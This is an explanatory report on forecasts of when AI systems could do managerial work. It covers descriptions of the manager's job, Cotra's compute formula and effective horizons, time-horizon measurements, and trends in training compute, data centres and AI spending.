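# When AI could do managerial work: forecasts and the trends in compute, data and engineering behind them

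## What managers do, and what a forecast about AI managers must specify

Forecasters of managerial AI try to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) systems could plan, allocate, coordinate, supervise and decide as managers do, up to running a whole company. Some estimate how much computation training such a system would take and when someone could afford it. Others measure what current systems can do and extend the trend, put systems in charge of simulated businesses, study workplaces that already use them, or ask experts for a date. Their answers differ by decades, partly because "manager" covers anything from drawing up a staff rota to answering to a board for a year's results.

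### Managerial work

The best-known description of the job comes from Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar who in the 1960s observed five chief executives for a week each, timing their activities with a stopwatch. *The Manager's Job* (Mintzberg, 1975) compares his results with the words "plan", "organise", "coordinate" and "control", which the French industrialist Henri Fayol had introduced in 1916. Mintzberg found that managers use these words to describe their work, but that the words poorly describe what an observer sees them do. He defined a manager as the person in charge of an organisation or one of its subunits, a definition that includes bishops and hockey coaches, and sorted the job into ten roles. Three concern people (figurehead, leader, liaison), three concern information (monitor, disseminator, spokesman) and four concern decisions (entrepreneur, disturbance handler, resource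 allocator, negotiator).

*The Manager's Job*, in bookseller Biblio's excerpt from the 1989 reprint, reports that half of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. Talk took up 78 percent of their time. Yet the same executives supervised as many as fifty development projects at once (a new product, an acquisition, a morale problem in a foreign division), and each project advanced through small decisions spread over a long period. Managerial work therefore looks like a series of very short tasks when timed, though most of what matters in it extends across many of them. The study could not follow this longer-running work to its end. Mintzberg conceded that a week was not long and that he was more interested in the pace of the work than in how issues unfolded, so his figures describe what managers do but don't show whether they did it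 well.

A broader description comes from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O*NET OnLine's *General and Operations Managers* scores each task for importance. Reviewing financial statements and activity reports scores highest, at 80, followed by directing production, pricing, sales or distribution, at 79. Scheduling staff scores 75; budgeting, 73; selecting, training and evaluating staff, 70; and setting policies and goals, 69. Of survey respondents, 93 percent say they make decisions every day that affect other people, money or the organisation's reputation, and 62 percent report very high responsibility for other workers' results.

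The two descriptions overlap enough to give a working definition. Managerial work is setting goals, planning, allocating people and money, hiring, coordinating, monitoring, and making decisions for a group whose results come later.

### One quarter of a regional manager's work

The example below is an invented operations manager who runs twelve shops for a retail chain. Each item corresponds to a task in the US database, and the delays are rough guesses.

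| Work in the quarter | What it leaves on paper | When anyone can tell whether it was done well |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly summary of sales and costs | A report of a few pages | The same day, against the accounts |
| Staff schedules | One table per shop | Within a week or two, as shifts run short or overstaffed |
| A price rise on a group of products | One line in a computer system | One to three months, as customers stay or leave |
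| A contract with a new supplier | A signed agreement | Several months, through the first busy season |
| Appointment of a shop manager | An offer letter | Half a year or longer |
| Proposal to close one shop and open another | A memo | A year or more |

The report and the schedules are short documents, and a reader can judge them on their text alone. The other four rows are commitments, but they also produce short documents, which causes much of the confusion about AI managers. An offer letter takes ten minutes to write, and an AI system may write it very well, but the letter's quality has almost no bearing on whether the chain has chosen the right person to run the shop.

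The time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was good is the *feedback delay*. A long delay makes a decision harder to judge because other things happen in the meantime. If a shop raises its prices and sales fall in the spring, the price rise may have caused the fall, or a competitor may have opened across the road. Nobody sees how the shop would have done under the candidate the manager turned down. OpenStax's *What are the roles that managers play in organizations?*, a chapter of an open textbook, notes that managers also often face high ambiguity and inadequate information when they make a decision.

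### Tasks, functions and posts

"AI will do the manager's job" can mean that AI does some managerial tasks, such as writing the monthly report. It can also mean that AI runs a whole managerial function, such as purchasing for all twelve shops, while a human director approves its decisions. Or it can mean that AI holds the post, commits the chain's money, and hires and dismisses staff without anyone above it approving individual decisions.

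Forecasters were already merging these claims in 1958, when two management scholars predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would eliminate middle management by the 1980s. Lee, who heads the AI company 01.AI, calls them half right in the commentary *AI agents need middle managers too*, because computers automated many of the tasks but never replaced the managers. The 1958 forecast would have been more accurate if it had been about tasks instead of jobs.

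Most technical research on the subject focuses on the function. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "manager agent", an AI system that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them to people or other AI systems, and follows them up. Under the proposal, a person keeps control of high-level objectives and oversight while the system handles moment-to-moment operations, an arrangement the paper calls "human-on-the-loop". In the paper's formal model, the manager agent can inspect work, split or reassign a task, or send a worker a message. The example actions do not include hiring, signing contracts or setting prices. The paper compares the system to a project manager. It would cover the first two of the six rows in the table above and parts of the others.

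Sign-off can also involve very different amounts of work. A director who reads every supplier contract before signing it still does some of the purchasing, while one who approves forty at a time does hardly any, though the two arrangements look the same on an organisation chart. A forecast about managerial functions means little unless it states how much the human checks and how often the human overrules the system.

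Not everyone agrees that a single function can be separated from the rest of a manager's job. Mintzberg thought that the ten roles form a whole. In his account, formal authority gives a manager status, status brings contacts, contacts bring information, and only the person with both the authority and the information can commit the unit to something new. Much of that information is gossip and conversation that managers never write down. He thought two or three people could share a managerial job only if they shared everything they knew. A human and an AI system splitting the job would face the same difficulty. In *Rounding out the Manager's Job*, he later describes himself as discouraged with "all those lists and circles", his own included, and looks for a single model of the job. If he is right, counting the roles AI can perform separately will overstate how much of the job it can do.

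Mintzberg's evidence is old, however, and offices now record far more than they did. In the US survey, 88 percent of these managers use email every day, though 86 percent also have face-to-face discussions every day. Lee says a system at his own company, which connects to all corporate records and communications, found that two teams had spent three months building the same feature without anyone noticing. This is a single anecdote, and Lee sells AI. But it bears directly on the step in Mintzberg's argument that depends on information staying in managers' heads, and that step looks weaker than it did in 1975.

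A manager also has to answer for what goes wrong, and better information does not change that. Lee accepts that an AI agent can price a contract but expects companies to still need managers who take responsibility for the consequences. Masters and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes most of the blame when a complicated system fails. They suggest detailed logs of the manager agent's actions as a partial remedy. Law and company rules determine whether an AI system may hold a manager's post and who is liable if it does, so a test of ability cannot settle a forecast about AI holding such posts.

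### Managing people and managing AI systems

Claims about AI managers also differ in who the subordinates are. A manager of people hires, trains and motivates them, and has to reconcile what each person wants with what the organisation needs. Little of this applies to a team of AI systems. Masters and colleagues note that a designer can often assume a known range of behaviour from AI workers, whereas human workers learn and adjust to how they are managed. Every manager has to monitor workers, which raises privacy questions when the workers are people.

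The manager of an all-AI team would still have to deal with people, though. In the studies Mintzberg reviewed, roughly 45 percent of managers' contacts were with subordinates, 45 percent with peers and outsiders, and 10 percent with superiors. If AI systems replaced every subordinate, more than half of the contacts would still be with people, such as suppliers, customers, colleagues in other departments and board members. An AI system's success at supervising forty other AI systems as they write software is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could run twelve shops.

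### How AI systems learn from results

A current AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A *training run* is the continuous process in which computers adjust these numbers until the model fits a body of data or experience. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run the model. It is measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less calculation, so researchers also use *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. For example, a method that halves the calculation needed for a given result doubles effective compute on the same machines.

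An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, observing the result of each. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher reward.

What the system learns then depends on where the reward comes from. One method has people rank the system's outputs, trains a second model to predict their rankings, and trains the system to score well with that second model. Another uses *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can check easily and automatically, such as by running tests on code. In the manager's quarter, a computer can check whether the totals in the monthly report agree with the accounts. It can't check the appointment of the shop manager this way, and people who rate the offer letter at the time will reward whatever looks like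 a good appointment.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a study of the compute that an economy-changing AI system might require, describes how training could work where feedback comes quickly. For customer service calls, a developer would train a model on internet text and then on transcripts of real calls, let it answer live callers, and improve it by reinforcement learning on ratings from customers or supervisors. A large firm handles a great many of these calls, each lasting a few minutes, whereas a chain of twelve shops appoints perhaps a handful of shop managers a year.

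Faster computation helps only partly. A model can work through experience much faster than a person, so Cotra counts experience in "subjective" seconds, meaning seconds at human speed, and distinguishes them from *wall-clock time*, the time that passes in the world. In a *business simulation*, a computer model of a firm or market that calculates the consequences of an agent's decisions, a year of trading can take minutes, but a year of trading with real customers still takes a year.

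### Two kinds of horizon

Forecasts of long-term ability use two measures with similar names. One is *effective horizon length*, a property of a training problem. It is how much experience, in seconds at human speed, a model must process on average before it is clear whether a change to the model helped. It is longer when consequences take a long time to appear or depend heavily on chance, when reward is rare, or when the most important situations seldom occur. Cotra puts it at a few minutes at most for the customer service calls, and probably less, because much of the learning is in producing sensible English, which gets feedback almost word by word. For appointing shop managers, it could be months or years.

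*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes to do them. METR (2026), the organisation behind the measure, stresses that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently.

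A competent manager may need an hour to work out a price rise, so by human working time it is a one-hour task. But customers take a quarter to respond, so a system that had to learn pricing from their response would face an effective horizon of months. A model could therefore do well on hour-long tests without having had any practice in getting prices right. METR adds that its tasks are self-contained, with no collaboration or long exchanges with a human. It therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year time horizon would mean handling a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or doing the whole job alone. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that even within software, difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with human working time.

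The two measures may be causally connected. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that developers train mostly on short tasks because these are cheap and easy to grade, while no AI in a data centre can practise founding a company a billion times a day. Models would then be weak at long tasks because they have had so little training on problems with long effective horizons. The explanation is plausible, but the group presents it as an interpretation and acknowledges that it uses "horizon" differently from Cotra.

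### From inputs to adoption

Every forecast of AI managers assumes, explicitly or not, that inputs (compute, data and engineering) produce measured capability, that this capability becomes performance in a firm, and that performance leads to adoption.

Inputs are the easiest part to observe. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, separates compute into how much companies will spend, how fast the price per FLOP falls and how long training runs last. Evidence of all three appears in accounts, price lists and construction plans. To predict capability from inputs, a forecaster needs either a past trend that relates the two or a model of how much training the ability requires. Cotra's model multiplies the calculation per second of experience by the amount of experience needed. Both methods work best where training data are plentiful, but data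 on year-long commitments are not plentiful.

How well a capable AI system performs in a firm also depends on its reliability and the cost of supervising it. METR cautions that a system with a given time horizon cannot necessarily be trusted with all shorter tasks, since some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Doubling the time horizon also does not necessarily double the amount of work automated, because a better system may need half as many interventions, but each may take longer if its failures are more complicated. Business simulations and studies of real workplaces both provide evidence on how capability translates into performance. Simulations can be repeated many times but use artificial customers, while workplace studies involve real customers but few repetitions.

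Adoption adds further delays. The AI Futures Project's model includes a term for the gap between a company having an AI system and releasing it to others. Buyers then need time to reorganise, and they may later change their minds. Lee recalls that Google tried to do without layers of managers in the early 2000s, but brought them back within months, after its co-founder Larry Page was overloaded with expense reports and staff disputes. The evidence on adoption comes from surveys of firms and employment records, which lag behind the changes they record.

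Experts who name a year for AI managers are judging every step in the forecast at once. Two of them can agree about compute and capability and still be decades apart because one is predicting when AI will do managerial tasks and the other when it will hold managerial posts. Events could settle only a much narrower question. For example, by a stated year, will an AI system set the prices, schedules and supplier contracts for a region of twelve shops with human staff for four consecutive quarters, with a director approving only appointments and contracts above a fixed sum, and will the region earn at least as much as the company's other regions? If the director also had to approve every price, schedule and contract, the answer could be yes years earlier.

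## How much compute it might take to train a system for long-term decisions

Running twelve shops for a year is a long-horizon problem in Cotra's sense, because evidence about many of the decisions arrives months later. Her 2020 model is the best-known attempt to calculate how much compute such delays add to training. It deals with a "transformative" model, a single AI system powerful enough to make the economy grow about ten times as fast, and a system doing a regional manager's job presumably wouldn't need to be that powerful. But her formula works for any horizon, so it can also be used to estimate how much more compute a job might need when its results take a year to appear instead of a second.

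*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the comparison of computers with brains to earlier forecasts by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) on the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. A machine that runs as fast as a brain still has to learn, and Cotra estimated how much compute that learning would take.

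### The formula

Cotra's formula for the compute needed is:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP that the model performs per subjective second | 10^16 |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | Anything from one second to several years |
| P | Number of parameters | 3 × 10^14 |
| K and α | Constants that link the number of parameters to the number of data points | 1,700 and 0.8 |

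Cotra bases F on the human brain, which she estimates performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and multiplies this by ten to allow for the state of AI design in 2020. She then derives P from F. Existing networks perform roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a system working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing F by this figure gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K and α come from theory and from measurements of how much more data larger models need.

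The model must process K × P^α data points, or about 6.5 × 10^14 with the central values. Each data point lasts one effective horizon, so multiplying by H gives seconds of experience, and multiplying that by F gives FLOP. A horizon of one second requires about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. A horizon of one hour requires 3,600 times as much, about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. A horizon of one year requires about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, and the model would process about 650 trillion subjective years of experience.

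Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates of the compute required are 10^31 FLOP for short horizons (with a middle value of 32 seconds), 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium horizons (8.8 hours) and 10^38 FLOP for long horizons (one year). She got these medians by combining whole probability distributions, so they don't match what the formula gives for single values. For 32 seconds, the central values would give 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

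Other estimates in her model don't use the horizon. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies that by a thousand, mainly because current systems need far more experience than a child does. She doubted the resulting 10^27, since several companies could already have paid for such a training run and none had produced a transformative model. At the other extreme, she estimates that all animal brains since the first neurons have performed about 10^41 FLOP. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, she gives her biological estimates a combined weight of 90 percent and leaves 10 percent for requirements above the evolution estimate.

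The same formula gives a far smaller number for a smaller system. Cotra considers a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, which puts the model between a bee's brain and a mouse's. The result is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. (The line printed in her document has 10^11 in place of the number of parameters. That would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and $4 billion, so her stated total depends on the smaller figure.)

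This example shows that the compute needed to train a model for managerial work depends as much on the model's size as on the length of its horizon. If a model this small could run a shop, training it with a one-year horizon would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, less than the transformative model needs with a one-second horizon. Nobody knows how large a model has to be to manage well, and Cotra did not investigate the question.

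### Why the horizon might be months or years

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how much experience current training methods use. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI's system for the battle game Dota 2 trained on 7,000 years. Cotra argues that a transformative model would keep meeting situations its training data did not cover, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

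She doubts that researchers will write a learning algorithm that efficient by hand. She expects them to use meta-learning, in which an ordinary, slow training process searches for a model that has its own faster way of learning. In her account, natural selection did something similar when it produced animals that learn well, over generations that lasted several months or years on average. If selection needed about a generation to distinguish the better of two learners, a training process might need about as much subjective time. She calls this a "naive" default.

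Part of this argument applies to management. Someone hired to run shops in an unfamiliar trade spends much of the first year getting to know the suppliers, staff and customers, so an owner comparing two candidates might have to wait a year to see which learned the business better. But the evolutionary comparison is a loose guide to how long a developer would have to wait. Natural selection provided only one noisy signal per life, whether the animal survived and reproduced, while a developer can grade a model many times within a single simulated year.

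Long-horizon training can also be held up by the wait for real-world results, which more compute can't shorten. If training takes a hundred successive rounds, each building on the results of the last, and every round has to wait a year for real customers to react, training takes a century, however many copies of the model run in parallel. Cotra concludes that long-horizon training could not run in real time. Developers would have to speed the model up, perhaps to thousands of processing steps a second, and people could supply only a tiny share of the feedback. She imagines many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. She also imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, which might take a few hours of real time, before a person grades the result. A model can prove theorems faster on a faster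 computer, but one trained this way to run a shop would learn only about simulated customers.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra also gives reasons why the horizon may be much shorter, and several fit managerial work well. An experienced director can often see on the day a supplier contract arrives that it is careless. If developers reward a model according to such judgements, it gets feedback within minutes on a decision whose results take months. Cotra compares this to adults praising a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can also avoid waiting for results by training the model to imitate good managers, but both methods limit the model to what people already understand.

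Her second suggestion is to build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. In her example, an owner is deciding whether to accept an offer for a company. The company would need many more users to be worth much more, and the owner has no promising idea for finding them. So the company isn't worth much more than the offer, the offer is good, and the owner accepts it. Each step takes moments, and a person could check it. Developers could train a model on such steps, let it chain many of them into a decision, and then train it to reach the same conclusion directly. DeepMind's chess and Go programs learned similarly, by searching through many moves and then imitating the outcome of the search.

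The last step in the example is the difficult one, because it takes a year or more to discover whether the company could find more users. An owner who is wrong about that can make a bad sale even if the rest of their reasoning is flawless. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules determine what position follows each move. Composed reasoning therefore shortens the horizon most where someone already knows how the business responds to decisions.

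Some long-term skill may come from practice on short problems. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on increasingly long sums would learn arithmetic itself and then handle sums of any length. Other long-term behaviour may be so simple that a few examples are enough. OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although Cotra estimates that a typical game lasts about twenty. It won largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy across the whole game. An AI manager could similarly succeed through excellent scheduling and stock control despite ordinary judgement about where to open shops, and its profits would then be weak evidence of how good its strategy was.

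The AI Futures Project argues that Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook in stages, without needing a single twenty-year skill. He programmed a website, raised money and hired staff, and regrouped when something failed. The skills he used to divide up the project and change course are harder to train than the skills for each stage, but there may be few of them.

Cotra's last reason applies to decisions that take little work but have slow results, such as choosing a shop manager. The model has to run only while it is choosing, not while the results unfold in the world or in a simulation that uses little compute. A venture capitalist's investment decisions are similar, since each takes days of study followed by years of waiting. Training a model to make such decisions may take close to the same amount of compute as training it on a short task, though developers still have to wait for the results or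 simulate them.

A real job mixes all these horizons, so the compute required depends on the proportions. If 1 percent of the training data had to consist of one-year problems, the average horizon would be at least 3.65 days, and the requirement would fall from 2 × 10^38 FLOP to about 2 × 10^36. Cotra also tries a model in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest problems, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. She remained very uncertain about which mix was right, and found that differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement among the people she consulted.

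### Whether a longer horizon really costs more

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of the formula on small systems. They trained models of many sizes on simple video games from a collection called Procgen, on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and on a toy task built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Raw game scores were a poor yardstick, because in some games the first few points take real skill and the next ten take little more. They therefore rated each model by its "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model in the same family could reach the same score. On this scale, performance I depended on the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the task E in a regular way:

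**I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)**

The remaining symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted for each task. If the model is too small or has too little experience, one of the two terms on the right stays large and performance stays low. Increasing both together improves performance with the least compute.

Hilton and colleagues found that the best model size for a given budget grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes earlier measurements for language models. The amount of training that a model of a given size needed differed far more, and was about 2,000 times greater for Dota 2 than for the digit task at its shortest horizon. Cotra's formula has the same structure, with similar exponents across tasks and a multiplier that depends on the task. However, Hilton and colleagues do not trust their exact exponents, because the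 learning curves were noisy and some of the larger models had trained for too short a time. Small errors in the exponent greatly change the result of Cotra's formula. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 without changing K would multiply the requirement by nearly 800.

The researchers varied the horizon itself only in the digit task. The system named the digit it saw and immediately received a reward of 1 if it was right. Each digit was unrelated to the last. The researchers then made the learning algorithm spread the credit for each reward over the most recent answers, using horizons from 1 to 256 steps. Only the latest answer had earned the reward, so a longer horizon added only noise. The number of answers needed to reach 99 percent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models.

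Because of the fixed amount, a longer horizon can raise the data requirement by much less than Cotra's multiplication implies. If a task's fixed part equals the data needed for 1,000 steps of horizon, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 raises the requirement by about 10 percent, whereas the formula would multiply it by 100. Lengthening it to 100,000 steps raises the requirement about a hundredfold, and beyond that point the requirement grows in proportion to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever reach that point.

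The digit task captures only one part of a manager's difficulty, working out which of many earlier decisions caused a result. The system's answers didn't affect which digits came next, whereas a manager who raises prices in spring faces different customers in summer. The system also never had to discover a strategy by trying things, and its rewards were frequent and accurate. Rare and noisy rewards could push the compute requirement back up, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Cotra's figures for long horizons are too high or too low.

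*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, reviews the wider evidence for the hypothesis that training compute rises in proportion to a task's horizon, with the same exponent on model size for every task. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so the horizons could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. The reviewer found weak theoretical support for the hypothesis and inconclusive experimental evidence, but judged that it could not be used for numerical forecasts even if true.

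Both ways of finding the multiplier fail in practice. The first is to measure it by training models of many sizes on the task. This is expensive and difficult to do accurately, and world-class teams have probably got the exponents wrong even for language and images. The second is to estimate it from the length of the feedback loops. This probably gives too high a figure, because someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback over periods much shorter than months. A new shop manager, for example, finds out the same afternoon that two people cannot cover the tills. Nobody knows how to divide a job into such loops or how much weight to give each one.

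Developers also rarely train a model directly on the hard task. They start with text prediction and add longer problems later, so most of the compute goes to short horizons. The reviewer suggested that one might apply the hypothesis to each phase of training separately, but had not tested this. For forecasting, the reviewer recommended keeping a broad spread of horizons, as Cotra did, and perhaps leaning towards the shorter ones, but called the review's own evidence weak. Still, the objection is strong for managerial work, since no one has measured the multiplier for any managerial task.

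### From requirements to dates

To convert a requirement in FLOP into a date, we have to assume how fast the largest training runs will grow. In 2020 the most advanced model, OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra's assumptions amounted to effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, whereas later data showed 10.7-fold growth. The number of years until a requirement is met is log(requirement / 10^23) / log(yearly growth factor). For a one-hour horizon at the slower rate, that is 11.3 / 0.556, or about 20 years. The table counts from the middle of 2020.

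| Effective horizon | Training FLOP required | Date at 3.6x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| One hour | 2 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| One year | 2 × 10^38 | 2048 | 2035 |

These dates are an illustration, not a forecast of AI managers. They use Cotra's brain-sized model and constants, and they assume that growth stays steady throughout and that the training data needed for each horizon exist. To reach the one-year requirement in 2035, developers would need about 200 million times as much actual calculation as GPT-3 used, along with algorithms more than ten million times as efficient.

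Even so, the table shows that lengthening the horizon from one second to one year adds about 13 years at the slower growth rate and about 7 at the faster one. Alexander argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters when the forecast spans twelve orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable view of Cotra's blended forecast, because her high and low estimates largely cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But averaging across horizons doesn't help someone forecasting when AI could do managerial work, because the dispute is over which horizon that work needs.

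He also considers the one-second case already ruled out, because existing AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is now doing tasks that take hours. But that is evidence about METR's time horizon, which is different from Cotra's effective horizon. If training mostly on quick feedback produces models that can do hours of work, that is evidence for short effective horizons. The one-second case remains open because, at 10.7x a year, effective compute would have reached about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by October 2026, less than a thirtieth of what that case requires.

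### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander asks why a model whose premises had held up so well gave a date that now looks about twenty years late. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which used data collected by Epoch to check Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. Davidson's version adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

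Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Their largest error was underestimating progress in algorithms. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but it roughly tripled each year. They also left out the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller error. Actual compute grew 3.6 times a year over the same period, coincidentally the same rate Cotra had expected for effective compute. Combined with the gains in algorithms, this made effective compute grow 10.7 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute.

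The estimate for algorithms rested mainly on one study of image recognition. Its researchers retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not work directly on a task that no one had yet achieved. Her caution explains only about a third of the error, since halving every 16 months is only about a 1.7x improvement a year. The choice of task was a bigger problem, because later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on the estimate for algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

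With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030. Faster growth explains only part of that shift, since the growth figures alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement, based on his estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate. The close match between 2030 and current opinion, which reassures Alexander, is weak support for the date, because current opinion could be wrong too and no one has yet trained the system whose compute requirement the model estimates. The report card tests how fast the inputs grew, but it can't test how much compute the system needs, which depends on the horizon.

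Some of Cotra's critics had found real weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such break so far. He considers the closest candidate, the rise around 2024 of models that do more calculation while answering, too small to count. But Yudkowsky also argued that the date would come before 2050 either way, because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would succeed early or, if it didn't, researchers would look for and find something better. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up well, with deep learning succeeding early.

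The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model was an elaborate wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Alexander rejects this because the end of Moore's law has not been the deciding factor. But he accepts the broader criticism that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has examined closely. Nostalgebraist had mentioned the algorithm estimate in passing as an example.

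With two more years of data than Cotra had, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency and the time compute prices take to halve. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median. If she had let yearly growth vary from 3.6x to 10.7x, the date for meeting the one-year requirement alone would have ranged from 2035 to 2048.

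## Trends in compute, spending and the length of training runs

The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval: 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4x a year, mostly because companies spent more. The report card on Davidson's model used 3.6x, so the growth rate depends on which AI models and years are included. Training compute would take a little over four years to grow a thousandfold at 5x a year, and almost five and a half at 3.6x.

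The most recent part of this trend is the least certain. As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a known compute estimate was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used. If growth after Grok 4 stayed between 4x and 6x a year, the largest run of late 2026 took between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

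### The machines

Large computers are easier to observe than training runs because they need buildings and power lines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4x to 2.7x), because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year. Power needs grew 2.0x a year and hardware costs 1.9x. The fastest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts.

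The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google, for example, discloses little about where it uses its own chips. Pilz and colleagues could have missed a large system, though they think the overall distribution is representative. They extrapolate to a machine in June 2030 that is a hundred times as fast as Colossus, uses two million chips, costs $200 billion in hardware and needs 9 gigawatts of power.

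So far, construction is ahead of that path. By November 2026 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about 7.5 times the capacity of Colossus about twenty months earlier. Capacity at the largest site now has to roughly double each year to reach the 2030 projection. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be slightly faster growth than that.

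If Colossus 2 ran at a third of its theoretical speed for nine months, it would perform about 10^28 FLOP. Training Cotra's small video-game model with a one-year horizon would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 17 times as much. Training her brain-sized model would take over a million times as much as the Colossus 2 run, even with a horizon of only an hour. Better algorithms shrink both gaps, but today's machines are much closer to being able to train a small managerial model than a brain-sized one.

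### The money

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5x a year, while each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2x a year, close to the measured trend. Most of the growth therefore depends on companies continuing to increase their spending several-fold each year.

Companies have so far found the money to keep expanding compute. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, made $156.1 billion in capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected $155.1 billion, and the same trend gives $770 billion for the whole year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter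 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

These totals are a poor guide to the size or growth of individual training runs, because the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

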